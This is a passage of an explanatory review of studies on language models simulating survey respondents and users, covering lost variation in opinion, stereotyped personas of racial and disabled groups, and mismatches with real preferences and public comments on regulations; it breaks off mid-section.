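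One question was whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The fine-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents, and GPT-4o's answers did not vary either. Most people do answer 1, but the average was 3.44 in Kenya and 2.23 in Nigeria. Developers have good reasons to train a chatbot to condemn domestic violence, but a team designing a service for abused women in Kenya would want to know how many people around those women think beating can be justified, and these models' answers don't show that. The example also shows that post-training can make countries look alike, as well as the people within them.

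Of all the models Ziaei tested, the base model's overall distribution of answers was the closest to the human one, but it often assigned those answers to the wrong people. On average, its predictions were off by 1.12 points, compared with 0.78 for the fine-tuned version. It also received a different kind of prompt, because a base model can't follow a chat.

How much spread the answers lose depends on the model and the method. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B on example answers reduced its spread only from 0.73 to 0.68 and left no gap between Western and other countries. When Ziaei instead rewarded Qwen for answers that were common among real respondents, the spread fell to 0.21, because always giving the most popular answer earned the highest reward.

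*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a study with predictions fixed in advance, is a little more encouraging. After fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey, the model could predict which questions people disagreed about most, but it underestimated how much. Without fine-tuning, it correctly predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four characteristics tested. A team could use results like these to decide which questions to ask real people, but not to estimate how divided people are.

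### Whether better prompts restore the variation

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely tokens more often, but this hardly helps. When Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned model's spread went from 0.50 to 0.51. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, found the same with Turkish data from the World Values Survey. The spread stayed at about half the human level at every temperature tested. Özkan points out that temperature varies the answers of each simulated person but doesn't supply the missing variation between people.

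Distribution-first prompting asks the model to estimate what percentage of a population would choose each option, instead of simulating individuals. The team can then assign answers to individual characters in those proportions. Özkan compared this with asking 40 characters, each based on a real Turkish respondent, to choose separately. On average across four scenarios, 69% of the characters chose the most popular option, while the direct estimates put its share at 36%. No real people had faced the scenarios, so the comparison shows only that the two methods disagree.

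When Özkan checked three models against real survey answers, direct estimates matched the overall distribution better by 7 to 10 points out of 100. But they overcorrected the spread, which rose from 0.40–0.56 times the human level to 1.26–1.37 times. A mathematical adjustment that left the average unchanged reduced it to 1.11 times.

Ziaei saw the same overshoot in GPT-4o, whose spread rose from 0.61 to 1.34 while its accuracy fell by 12 points. Direct estimates restored disagreement about wife-beating, but they also showed twice the real spread of opinion on the importance of family, about which people are nearly unanimous. A team that used this method would see more minority opinions but could not be sure that anyone held them.

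Models can get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compared models with survey respondents in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden. In all four countries, adults under 35 were lonelier than those aged 65 or over, by 0.9 to 1.3 points on a scale from 3 to 9. When the models answered as individual respondents, Mistral Small 4 portrayed older people as clearly lonelier than younger people in three countries, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in two. This fits the stereotype that old people are lonely.

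Asking for percentages reduced the error in the age gap for both Terra and Mistral in every country. In France, where the real gap was 1.00 point, Terra's estimate improved from 0.23 to 0.95. Mistral's error fell by half, but its estimates still showed almost no difference between young and old. DeepSeek V4 Flash got the direction of the gap right when it played individuals, and asking it for percentages made its age gap less accurate. The new prompt changed both the task and the form of the answer, so the researchers can't tell which change helped.

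Özkan is more pessimistic about simulated groups. Changing a relevant detail in the prompt moved Qwen's estimate of average opinion by 1.13 points on a 10-point scale, while changing an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. If irrelevant details matter that much, a difference between two simulated groups may reflect the wording of the prompt rather than anything the model has learned about those groups.

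Bang and colleagues kept the simulated individuals but gave them more individuality. They first tried the usual remedies on Qwen: a higher temperature, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and life stories. These made opinions on unrelated issues less closely linked, as they are in real people, but mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. Real respondents switched sides on an issue in 8.1% of cases when asked again ten days later, compared with 15% to 18% for personas given the usual remedies. If a simulated claimant in a design study wants a paper form on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday, the data become more varied, but designers learn nothing about real claimants.

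Their alternative, the latent-predisposition persona, adds three stable traits to the profile: how closely the person follows politics, how important they find six broad values (such as tradition, security and fairness), and where they depart from the party line. A persona might, for example, be "noticeably more liberal" than like-minded people on regulating banks. Personas who rarely follow politics get the most departures, because political scientists have found that such people tend to form opinions issue by issue. The researchers then sharpen the model's probabilities so that a persona gives much the same answer each time, and adjust the totals to match real survey results for each party.

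These personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases on Qwen, close to the human rate. They reproduced the links between people's opinions more accurately than other methods with about equally consistent answers, in all six combinations of survey and open model. Their error still exceeded the difference between two samples of real people. On GPT-6.1 Sol, a plain instruction to be diverse worked better once the totals matched those for each party.

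This is the most convincing of the remedies, but the researchers supply the variation it restores. The adjustment uses tables of real answers by party to correct the gap between parties. The invented town would need similar tables for each type of disability, and these would already contain much of what the designers wanted the model to estimate. The method also assigns values at random with the same odds for everyone, so blind and sighted personas would be equally likely to find security "very important", whatever real blind people think. A town that used such personas would see realistic disagreement among claimants, but it could not learn from them whether blind claimants hold different values from anyone else.

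## Simulated speech compared with what people say of themselves

Designers who consult a model mostly read sentences rather than percentages. A survey comparison can't show whether the model gives a group's reasons or describes the group's lives in a way its members would recognize. To test this, some researchers have asked people to write about themselves, put the same questions to models and compared the texts. Others have asked members of a group, or people close to them, to judge what the models wrote.

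### Insiders' and outsiders' accounts

A model's account of blind people may match what sighted people say about them rather than what blind people say of themselves. Angelina Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For each of 16 identities, 100 insiders answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders, who did not share the identity, answered on behalf of someone who did. The identities covered race, gender, combinations of the two, generation and disability.

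In the summer of 2023, the researchers gave the same questions to Llama 2, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model answered 100 times per identity, following an instruction such as "Speak from the perspective of a non-binary person living in America." One question was about what it is like to have that identity in American society today. Two more were about political topics that tend to divide the groups, which for disability were immigration and climate change. For race and gender, the models also did small tasks, such as explaining whether a message was offensive.

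The researchers first removed phrases like "as a woman" from the answers. They then turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For every model answer, they measured the distance to the nearest insider's answer and to the nearest outsider's. If a model answering as a blind claimant gave answers that were on average 0.4 from the nearest blind person's and 0.3 from the nearest sighted person's, it would sound more like a sighted person imagining blindness. The researchers repeated the comparison with five other measures, including one based on the words that two answers share.

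Each question had 24 comparisons, from six measures applied to four models. On what life is like in America, the models were significantly closer to what outsiders said than to what group members said of themselves in 23 of the 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, the counts out of 48 were 15 for white people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 32 for non-binary people, and just over half for women and Generation Z. The small tasks showed no such pattern, since identity made little difference to the answers.

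The researchers suggest that models misportray groups that outsiders write about more than members do. This could explain the result for white people, since white Americans rarely mention their race. Outsiders also write a good deal about blind and non-binary people. The explanation fits the evidence that outsiders write much of the training text about a group, but the researchers did not trace any answer back to its source. In one answer about immigration, a simulated person with impaired vision regrets that they may "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", although few sighted people base their views on immigration on seeing the border.

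Several details weaken the finding. Insiders' and outsiders' own answers often did not differ significantly, so it may mean little that a model's answers were closer to one than the other. The two groups' answers differed most clearly for Black people and Black women, who were not among the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently. The impaired vision category also included colorblind people, whose daily lives may have little in common with those of blind people.

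Some of the human answers may also have come from a chatbot. One of the researchers read the answers for four identities and judged that 8 of the 100 outsiders who wrote about women had used one, but none of the insiders. For non-binary people, the counts were 6 outsiders and 2 insiders. The researchers kept these answers in. Because their main measure uses the nearest human answer, a few chatbot-written answers among the outsiders could have made the models look more like outsiders than they were. This may have contributed to the results for women and non-binary people, but it can't explain the whole pattern. The researchers did not publish such counts for white people or people with impaired vision.

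Models and outsiders might also write alike for a simpler reason. An outsider who knows little about a group has to write in generalities, and so does a model given three facts about its persona. Whichever reason is right, if a model answering as a blind claimant writes much what a sighted person would have imagined, it adds little to what the invented town's sighted designers could have come up with on their own.

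### Variety within a group, and other ways to prompt

Angelina Wang and colleagues also found that all four models' answers varied less than people's on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically chose only three of the five positions on a scale. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) attributes the loss of diversity to post-training. Post-training is probably not the only cause, since Wizard Vicuna's answers were also too uniform, even though its developers had removed moralizing examples from its post-training data.

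In free text, this flattening within a group leaves out some experiences. Models answering as non-binary people often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same difficulty. Among the non-binary people who answered for themselves, one uses both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary. A team designing the name and gender fields of a form would learn more from those two answers than from 100 responses repeating the complaint about pronouns.

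The researchers tried three alternatives to the plain identity prompt, including a higher temperature and names in place of identity labels. When they raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, its answers became nonsense but were still less varied in meaning than people's. Using names worked better. Replacing "a Black man" with "Darnell Pierre", for example, usually moved answers closer to those of Black insiders, perhaps because web pages give their authors' names more often than their race. The prompts with names also told the model to speak "exactly like" the person, which may explain part of the improvement. The effect was weaker for white people, and no name indicates that someone is blind.

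The third alternative is to use non-demographic personas, which suits teams that only want a wide range of ideas, such as possible harms of a new app. The researchers compared personas based on race, gender, age or disability with ones based on personality types, political leanings, star signs and short invented biographies. Every model could produce its widest range of answers without the demographic personas. The biographies usually produced the most variety, partly because their details appeared in the answers, and star signs also did well on Wizard Vicuna. Because non-demographic personas can produce as much variety, variety from demographic prompts is not evidence that the model can accurately represent how those groups differ.

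### Marked words and caricature

Embeddings can show that two sets of texts differ, but not how. An earlier method, from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), picks out the words responsible for the difference. It relies on the observation that people tend to leave a dominant group's identity unstated. American texts, for example, often mention a person's race only if the person isn't white. Cheng et al. had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe themselves as people of 15 combinations of race and gender, then looked for "marked words", which distinguish a group's descriptions from those of white people and men.

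The method compares the odds of a word in two sets of texts. In simplified form:

z = (log odds in set 1 − log odds in set 2) ÷ √(1/count in set 1 + 1/count in set 2)

Suppose a model writes 2,000 words as blind claimants and 2,000 as sighted ones, and uses "independence" 20 times in the first set and 5 times in the second. The odds are 20 to 1,980 and 5 to 1,995, and their natural logarithms differ by 1.39. Dividing that difference by √(1/20 + 1/5) = 0.5 gives a z-score of about 2.8. A z-score above 1.96 is statistically significant, so "independence" is a marked word for blind claimants. The full method also accounts for how common the word is in a larger body of text, which makes rare words less likely to qualify by chance.

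Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky also compared the models' personas with descriptions that Black and white Americans had written of themselves for an earlier study. They counted how often each used words from a published list of racial stereotypes. The models used more of these words, but only those that sound neutral or flattering, such as "tall" and "athletic". GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. A count based on a fixed list would therefore have missed much of what set the Black personas apart, such as the "strength and resilience" that one of GPT-4's Black women sees in her own eyes in the mirror.

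A persona can also keep returning to its identity when the question is about something else. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call this caricature and measure it in two steps. First, they train a program to distinguish the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person". If it can't, there is no caricature. They then score every text by how far its language leans away from the topic and toward the persona's identity:

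exaggeration = (persona on the topic − "person" on the topic) ÷ (persona with no topic − "person" on the topic)

If the score is 0.1 for an unspecified person commenting on the town's benefits form, 0.5 for a blind persona talking about nothing in particular, and 0.4 for the same persona commenting on the form, the exaggeration is (0.4 − 0.1) ÷ (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75. Although the persona is supposed to be discussing the form, it talks mostly the way it does when its only subject is being blind.

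GPT-4's non-binary, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had some of the highest caricature scores in simulated online forums and interviews. Black personas also scored among the highest in the forums, as did 80-year-old personas in the interviews. Broad topics such as health led to more caricature than specific ones, so designers would do better to ask a persona about the third page of a benefits form than about benefits in general.

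The score doesn't use human answers, so it can reveal one kind of failure but can't show that a persona is accurate. Personas of women scored low, although one, when given no topic, wrote happily that her new vacuum cleaner had made cleaning easier.

### Self-descriptions from 126 people

For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected self-descriptions to compare with the models' personas. They asked Americans on Prolific six open questions about themselves, their traits, their skills, their average day, their aspirations and the core values that guide their decisions. After removing people whose answers looked AI-written, they had 756 texts by 126 people, including 28 Black, 26 Asian, 23 white, 22 American Indian or Alaska Native and 21 Hispanic or Latino participants. They recruited extra Indigenous participants to have enough to analyze.

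In the spring of 2025, they then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions in the role of each of the 126 people. The prompts came in four versions, the shortest giving only the person's race and the longest adding age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. This made 126 × 3 × 4 = 1,512 personas. The table shows some of the marked words for four groups, compared with white people or white personas.

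| Group | Marked words in the models' texts | Marked words in people's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | ancestor, land, traditions, elders, wisdom | learn, helping, business, festival, native |
| Asian | immigrant, heritage, expectations, kimchi | learning, math, patient, anime, games |
| Black | resilience, justice, jazz, Atlanta | skills, analytical, career, tech, friendly |
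| Hispanic or Latino | abuela, roots, salsa, arroz | technical, science, God, design, freedom |

The models' words mostly concern ancestry, food and hardship, while people's own words concern work, interests and beliefs. People's own words also include stereotypes, such as "math" and "anime", and with about 25 people in each group, one enthusiast could put a word on the list. Still, the two columns would give a design team very different impressions. Someone designing a benefits form for Native Americans might add traditional patterns after reading the models' words, but a section for business owners after reading people's own.

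The study's 2025 preprint shows some of the texts side by side. A model asked to play an African American woman who works in engineering listed resilience among her defining traits. A human participant introduced herself as a single parent of five who volunteers as a patient advocate. She spends a lot of time in doctors' offices because of a weak immune system and is determined to keep working. Her description doesn't mention race, but it includes several things the designer of a health or benefits service would want to know.

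Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also compared the tone of the texts. On a scale from −1 to 1, the models' Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.48 for Hispanic participants. Four further measures, which the researchers group under creativity, describe how the texts vary:

| Measure | What it captures | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | How far apart the texts in a group are in meaning | 1.62–1.71 | 1.91 |
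| Novelty | How much a group's variety departs from that of all the texts | 0.31–0.45 | 0.11 |
| Surprisal | How far each sentence moves from the one before | 1.17–1.27 | 1.28 |
| Complexity | How unusual and how varied the words are | 1.69–1.72 | 0.66 |

The models' responses were more elaborately worded than real people's but covered a narrower range of ideas. When prompts gave only race, diversity was 1.10 for Native American personas and 1.68 for white ones, compared with 1.91 and 1.92 for real people. The responses' high novelty reflects exaggerated differences between racial groups rather than originality.

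These numbers are only good for rough comparisons. The diversity and complexity scores are higher than the published formulas allow, so the researchers must have scaled them in some way they don't explain. And a prompt that gives only race is identical for all 22 Native American participants, so the models' answers were unlikely to vary as much as the participants' own. The longest prompts are a fairer test, and with those the models' answers were still less diverse than people's.

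The researchers name six harms, several of which overlap. Stereotyping reduces people to racial symbols, and exoticism makes their culture seem colorful and strange. They call it disparagement when personas are defined by struggle, even in an admiring tone, dehumanization when the mundane and contradictory parts of a life are left out, and erasure when a group's members are made interchangeable. The sixth harm, lower quality of service, follows if products rely on worse personas for some groups than for others. The researchers infer these harms from the texts and did not observe anyone being harmed.

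The comparison also favors the human texts in some ways. The models' prompts stated a race, whereas the survey invited people to describe themselves without drawing attention to race. Participants had at most half an hour to write six answers of at least 500 words each, or 100 words a minute, so they must have rushed and written far less than the instructions asked. This alone could explain much of the gap in complexity. The program that screened out AI-written answers may also have removed some people who write in a polished style. However, the uneven prompts reflect what designers do. A designer who wants a Black woman's view has to tell the model that she is Black, and the model then overemphasizes her race, even when the prompt also gives her job and marital status.

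### Cheerful accounts of disability

Models are also too cheerful when they write as disabled people. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,250 posts by disabled people in six Reddit communities with 1,080 posts written by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral. The models wrote in the role of someone who was blind, deaf, autistic or depressed, had cerebral palsy, or had an unspecified disability. A program that scores the tone of words rated 53% of the real posts as negative and between 96% and 99.7% of each model's posts as positive.

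Marked words in the models' posts included "journey", "community", "grateful" and "inclusion". Those in the real posts included "job", "pain", "school", "doctor" and "money". The second list is far more useful to the town's designers because it consists largely of reasons people apply for benefits.

People often go to such forums for advice or support when something has gone wrong, and one of the six communities is about depression, so the real posts probably exaggerate how unhappy disabled people are in general. The models had to introduce themselves on social media, which invites a brighter tone. But these differences don't easily explain why a program trained to detect signs of depression found none in any of GPT-4o mini's posts, including the 60 it wrote as a person with depression.

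The cheerfulness of simulated disabled people seems to depend on the format. Bombieri and colleagues cite a study in which models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, filled in questionnaires as disabled people. These simulated respondents had less education, lower incomes and lower life satisfaction, in line with the usual stereotypes. A team that used both questionnaires and written accounts could get a simulated claimant who rates her life as poor but writes that she is grateful for every day. Faithful survey answers therefore don't show that a model's prose is faithful, or vice versa.

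### What reviewers notice

A program that scores tone would count a grateful claimant as a success, but disabled readers may not. *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023) reports on 19 focus groups in which 56 disabled people questioned a chatbot about disability. Each session began with prompts such as a request for a story about a disabled person doing their job. Participants then continued the conversation as they liked and discussed each reply. Most of the stories were about disabled people rather than in their voice, so the study tested how the model portrayed them, not how it performed as a synthetic user.

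Participants rarely found the stories blatantly offensive or toxic, which is what automatic filters look for. They objected to patterns they knew from films and their own lives, including stories that exist to inspire nondisabled people and stories in which a nondisabled person rescues a disabled one. Each sentence in a rescue story may be kind, but the nondisabled character is the one who solves the problem. A word count would miss this pattern, but it affects design because a team that sees only claimants who depend on a helper may build the form for the helper.

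Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied Persona-L, a tool that creates personas with Down syndrome for designers to question. Before each answer, the tool looks up relevant passages in a collection of public material about people with Down syndrome and adds them to the prompt. Ten caregivers and specialists, including therapists, each created three personas, interviewed one and marked anything stereotypical in its answers.

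The participants found most of the content accurate. The personas mentioned visual schedules, checklists and social skills groups, which the participants knew from practice. They objected to the delivery. "Everything is happy," said one participant, who thought the constant cheer denied people with Down syndrome a full range of emotions. Others said the answers were too long and too polished, more like a job interview than a conversation with a 12-year-old. One participant recognized her stepbrother in a persona that liked to help with cooking, but said he would just jump up and do it without ever announcing it.

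This detail matters if the tool is meant to show designers how people communicate. A team that practiced on articulate personas might build a service that requires users to explain what they want. Another participant said the answers seemed to come from websites about Down syndrome, which fits the finding that models' answers resemble those of outsiders.

Persona-L also had a detector that flagged stereotypes. It scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but on only a few dozen test sentences, and GPT-4 had written most of the Down syndrome examples from 30 originals. Participants found stereotypes that a detector limited to single sentences could not catch, in the overall tone of the conversation and in the menu for creating a persona. The menu stopped at age 40 because the source material covered people between 10 and 40, and several participants took this to mean that people with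 Down syndrome don't live any longer.

Models are no substitute for disabled reviewers, though they have some strengths. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), disabled people found that models' explanations of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people, lacked nuance, made incorrect assumptions and came across as judgmental. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled participants compared GPT-4o's notes on ableist language with those written by trained members of the disability community. They agreed with both equally but preferred GPT-4o's, which they found more consistent and easier to read, although they valued the emotional depth and cultural grounding of the human notes.

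The second result counts in the model's favor, but it is also a reason for caution about reviews. People can prefer a text because it is well written, so a team that asks reviewers whether they like a simulated claimant may learn mainly that the model writes well. The team would learn more by asking what the claimant gets wrong or leaves out.

### Whom a few reviewers can speak for

No people with Down syndrome took part in the study of Persona-L. Wu and colleagues argue that caregivers can be a reliable proxy when someone can't give feedback directly, and cite research in which caregivers reported accurately on quality of life. But caregivers are outsiders too, and their interests can differ from those of the people they care for. Angelina Wang and colleagues give the example of autistic people who want accommodations and less stigma, while their relatives may press for medical treatment.

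Some of the caregivers' corrections were also generalizations. One said that none of the children with Down syndrome she had worked with were good at teamwork. Another thought that a job as a waiter would suit only someone "very high functioning". If Persona-L's developers followed this advice, they might replace a model's stereotype with a caregiver's. The participants also disagreed about what counts as a stereotype, and several stressed that people with Down syndrome differ too much for any one persona to represent them. Some speak in single words, while others are talkative and independent.

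Reviewers who belong to the group have a narrower version of the same problem. Gadiraju and colleagues recruited a broad range of participants, but only two of the 56 were deaf and only one was non-verbal. Participants in AI studies are also self-selected. Most research on online ableism concerns Western audiences and models, as Phutane and Vashistha point out in *Disability Across Cultures*, an audit of how well Western and Indian models recognize ableism in India. A blind reviewer in Boston may spot what is wrong with a model's simulation of a blind American but be unable to judge its simulation of a blind farmer in Bihar.

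Reviewers are more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept it. One blind claimant in the invented town can show that the persona is wrong if she knows that no screen reader works the way it describes. But if she says that the persona sounds right, she can vouch only for her own experience and that of people she knows. Suppose one in ten blind claimants also has hearing loss and can't use the audio version of the form. If the team chose three blind reviewers at random, there would be a 73% chance (0.9³) that all of them could hear it, and with ten reviewers the chance would be 35%. They could then approve the simulated claimant in good faith, and the team still wouldn't know that some real claimants can't use the form.

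## What happens when design teams consult simulated people

The comparisons so far tested models' answers outside any design project. In a project, a team uses such answers at successive steps, as it imagines users, shows them alternatives, asks them to comment on a draft and decides which comments to act on. People left out at one step are unlikely to be considered at the next.

### Who gets imagined

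A team that asks a model for ten American housekeepers will probably get ten Hispanic housekeepers, although only about half of real ones are Hispanic. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares official US employment figures for 2023 with profiles of people in 41 occupations written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. DeepSeek wrote 1,000 profiles per occupation, and each of the others wrote 10,000. The prompt gave only the occupation and the country, so the models supplied each person's gender and ethnicity.

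They measured how varied the profiles were with entropy:

entropy = −(sum over all groups of share × log₂ of that share)

Entropy is 0 if everyone in an occupation has the same gender and 1 if half are men and half are women. Real occupations averaged 0.66, the value for an 83–17 split. GPT-4's profiles averaged 0.30, equivalent to 95–5, and Mistral's averaged 0.15, equivalent to 98–2. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile the same gender. Gemini's profiles varied more, and their spread across racial groups nearly matched the official figures, but 99.9% of its housekeepers were Hispanic.

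On average across models and occupations, the share of Hispanic workers was 17 percentage points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. The share of white workers was 31 points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low. Part of the white shortfall arises because the official figures also count most Hispanic workers as white, whereas the models nearly always gave each person one label. This double counting explains little of the shortfall for Black workers. They hold roughly one in eight US jobs, so a 9-point shortfall leaves out most of them.

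The repeated profile does not always follow a stereotype. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. It is unclear whether the models overrepresent or underrepresent women overall, because van der Linden and colleagues report a small surplus on average but a shortfall of 6 points in the regression that pools the models. The evidence for a lack of variety is firmer, so asking for more personas may only produce more copies of the same one.

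The profiles also tended to omit the pay gap between men and women, which could matter to a team designing for workers. Across the occupations with enough data, the median gap in the official figures was $7,592 in men's favor, but three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries.

The audit covered race and gender but not disability. If models treat "benefits claimant" as they treat "housekeeper", the designers in the invented town could ask for twenty claimants and get twenty nearly identical personas. They could specify a different disability for each, but they would leave out any they had not thought of. The experiments on target segments showed that even a varied set of personas can lead a team to choose the wrong group to build for first.

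### What the imagined people prefer

A team with several designs to compare can run a preference test, in which participants choose one and usually explain why. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) repeated 29 such tests with language models. Different organizations had run the original tests with a total of 2,073 people on UXtweak, an online research platform. The tests contained 78 choices between designs such as app screens, notifications and illustrations, and the models received the same images and questions as the people.

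In the basic version, GPT-4.1 read a summary of the whole audience, including ages, education and personality traits, and answered for 20 people at a time. Five other versions each differed from the basic one in one way.

| Version | Choices on which simulated and real answers differed significantly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, answering for a described audience | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, a reasoning model | 38% |
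| Lower temperature | 41% |
| Unlikely tokens excluded | 38% |
| No details about the audience | 46% |
| One described person at a time | 91% |

GPT-4.1 picked the audience's favorite in 53% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. Since the simulated participants spread their choices over 2.6 designs on average, guessing among them would have been right perhaps 40% of the time. Both models did better than that, but a team that relied on either would often have built a less popular design.

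The percentages in the table probably understate the disagreement. The original tests had about 70 participants each, so only fairly large differences would be significant, and choices with no significant difference were not necessarily good matches. With 78 choices, Kuric and colleagues could also easily have missed a moderate improvement between versions, so the lack of a significant change is weak evidence for their conclusion that the newer model and the other settings don't help.

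The simulated audience was usually more evenly divided than the real participants. Its entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even split, averaged 0.93, compared with their 0.86. For two designs, those values are equivalent to splits of 65–35 and 72–28. When GPT-4.1 answered as one person at a time, entropy fell to 0.28, equivalent to about 95–5. The simulation's setup alone could therefore lead a team to conclude either that both designs would do or that nearly everyone wants the same one.

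Describing the audience made almost no difference. The study did not break its results down by demographic group, so it can't show whose preferences the models misjudged most. But if GPT-4.1 chooses much the same designs with or without a description of the audience, its choices are unlikely to reveal how audiences' preferences differ.

The explanations reveal more about what a team would miss. Real participants compared specific differences between the designs, brought up feelings, and complained about unfamiliar words. Some disliked every option, and some objected to sharing information that a design mentioned. The models accepted the unfamiliar words without question and never said they disliked every option. They often praised a design's clarity or "vibe", or the visibility of buttons that were identical in every version. Some comments resembled general guidelines, such as advice to make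 the text accessible to non-native speakers.

That advice is reasonable, but a designer could have found it in any handbook. A claimant who reads English as a second language would be more useful because she could point to the word on the form that she doesn't understand.

All three researchers work at UXtweak, which runs a platform that companies use to test designs with real participants, so they have an interest in the result. They published their statistics but could not release the original tests, which belong to the companies that ran them.

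### When a simulated answer was enough

Simulation can lead to the right decision when the team needs only the most common answer. In February 2026, Nielsen Norman Group, a user research and training firm, put a question from one of its surveys to 120 synthetic respondents on a commercial platform. The question asked which professional field covers the work of studying people's needs and recommending how to improve a product. The firm already had answers from 604 technology and design professionals.

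Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, published in October, reports that human and synthetic respondents' answers both showed "UX", short for user experience, was still the dominant name. About 70% of the people used a UX term, compared with 84% of the synthetic respondents. A team deciding what to call a job or a web page would have chosen correctly using either set of answers.

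The conditions were favorable because technology and design professionals write a great deal online about what to call their work, and one answer was far ahead of the rest. The platform sometimes rephrased the question and presented it as an interview, but the lead was too large for the wording to matter much.

However, the synthetic respondents gave far fewer distinct answers. About 30% of real people used no UX term, compared with roughly half that share of simulated respondents. Underrepresenting those people matters little for a question about job titles. But when the town asks claimants how they would confirm a claim, a rare answer such as "I can't speak on the phone" may be the most important one it gets.

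Companies have reported other successes. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive of 57 surveys in which 9,300 people rated ideas for personal-care products. The simulation reached about 90% of the reliability of the human surveys, though the researchers compared stated intentions, not actual purchases. MeasuringU's *A Review of Experiments with Synthetic Users* reports that the consulting firm EY used a commercial simulator to reproduce a 3,600-person wealth survey in a day instead of six months, and found strong agreement between the two sets of results.

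These results suggest that simulation sometimes works for product research. But they concern familiar consumer goods and finances, and as with digital twins, close overall agreement can hide errors about small groups.

### What they say about a draft

A draft gives people something specific to object to. US federal agencies publish most proposed regulations, invite anyone to comment, and must respond to the significant comments before finalizing a rule. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. They also showed five models the provisions of 558 proposals and asked what points the public would raise. The models were GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama 3, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5, both run with little reasoning.

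Another model compared each simulated point with the three most similar points from real comments on the same proposal. Only 18% to 30% of the simulated points matched a real one, depending on which model generated them. Most of the others made a different point about a topic that people had discussed. The simulating models also commented on nearly every provision, whereas real commenters concentrated on the few that concerned them.

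The two sets of comments differed sharply in what they asked for and how they argued.

| Share of points | GPT-5 mini | Real commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a modification | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposed the provision | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Argued about procedure, such as unclear wording | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Appealed to values, such as fairness | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Drew on personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

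A design team that consults simulated people to learn what people value would miss most of the relevant comments. More than a quarter of the points made by real people appealed to values, but fewer than one in twenty simulated points did. If the invented town published its plan to confirm claims by phone, a model might produce a request to define how many times a caseworker must try to call. A claimant who can't use a phone would tell the town to drop the plan or offer another way to confirm claims.

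Spangher and colleagues then had each model write as seven kinds of commenter, including a company, a labor union, an advocacy group and an individual citizen. Together, the personas covered more of the points real people had made, with coverage rising from 27% to 54% for GPT-4o mini. But most of the gain came from the personas producing nearly four times as many points. The share of simulated points that matched a real one changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points for any model.

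Giving a model a persona, such as a union, barely moved its comments toward the points that group had raised. A persona's points matched those of its own group 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as expected by chance, and those of other groups 1.03 to 1.07 times as often.

Personas did change which side a model took when its point and a real one were about the same issue. GPT-5 agreed with unions on 76% of such points when it wrote as a government agency and on 51% when it wrote as an individual citizen. In the town, a model told to answer as a deaf claimant might switch from supporting phone confirmation to opposing it, but on the grounds that the notice period is too short. The designers would see a change of opinion and might not realize they had learned nothing about deafness.

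Spangher and colleagues suggest that the language of the proposals is responsible. A proposed rule consists of section numbers, defined terms and legal formulas. A prompt containing that text makes the model likely to continue in the style of lawyers and officials, and a short description of a union may be too weak to counteract this. Opinion surveys use more ordinary language, which could explain why personas have had more effect there. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a plain-language version of the same proposal should produce better results.

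One of their experiments suggests that the model lacked information. When they gave GPT-5 evidence taken from real comments on other proposals, such as studies and statutes, the share of its points that matched a real one rose from 18.1% to 24.7%, a larger gain than with personas. But its coverage of real points fell from 38% to 29%, and GPT-5 mini gained much less. Each persona had only one paragraph of description and one attempt, so a richer prompt might do better.

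### The apparent gain for labor

An earlier version of the study seemed to show that the models represented unions unusually well. It used a measure called lift:

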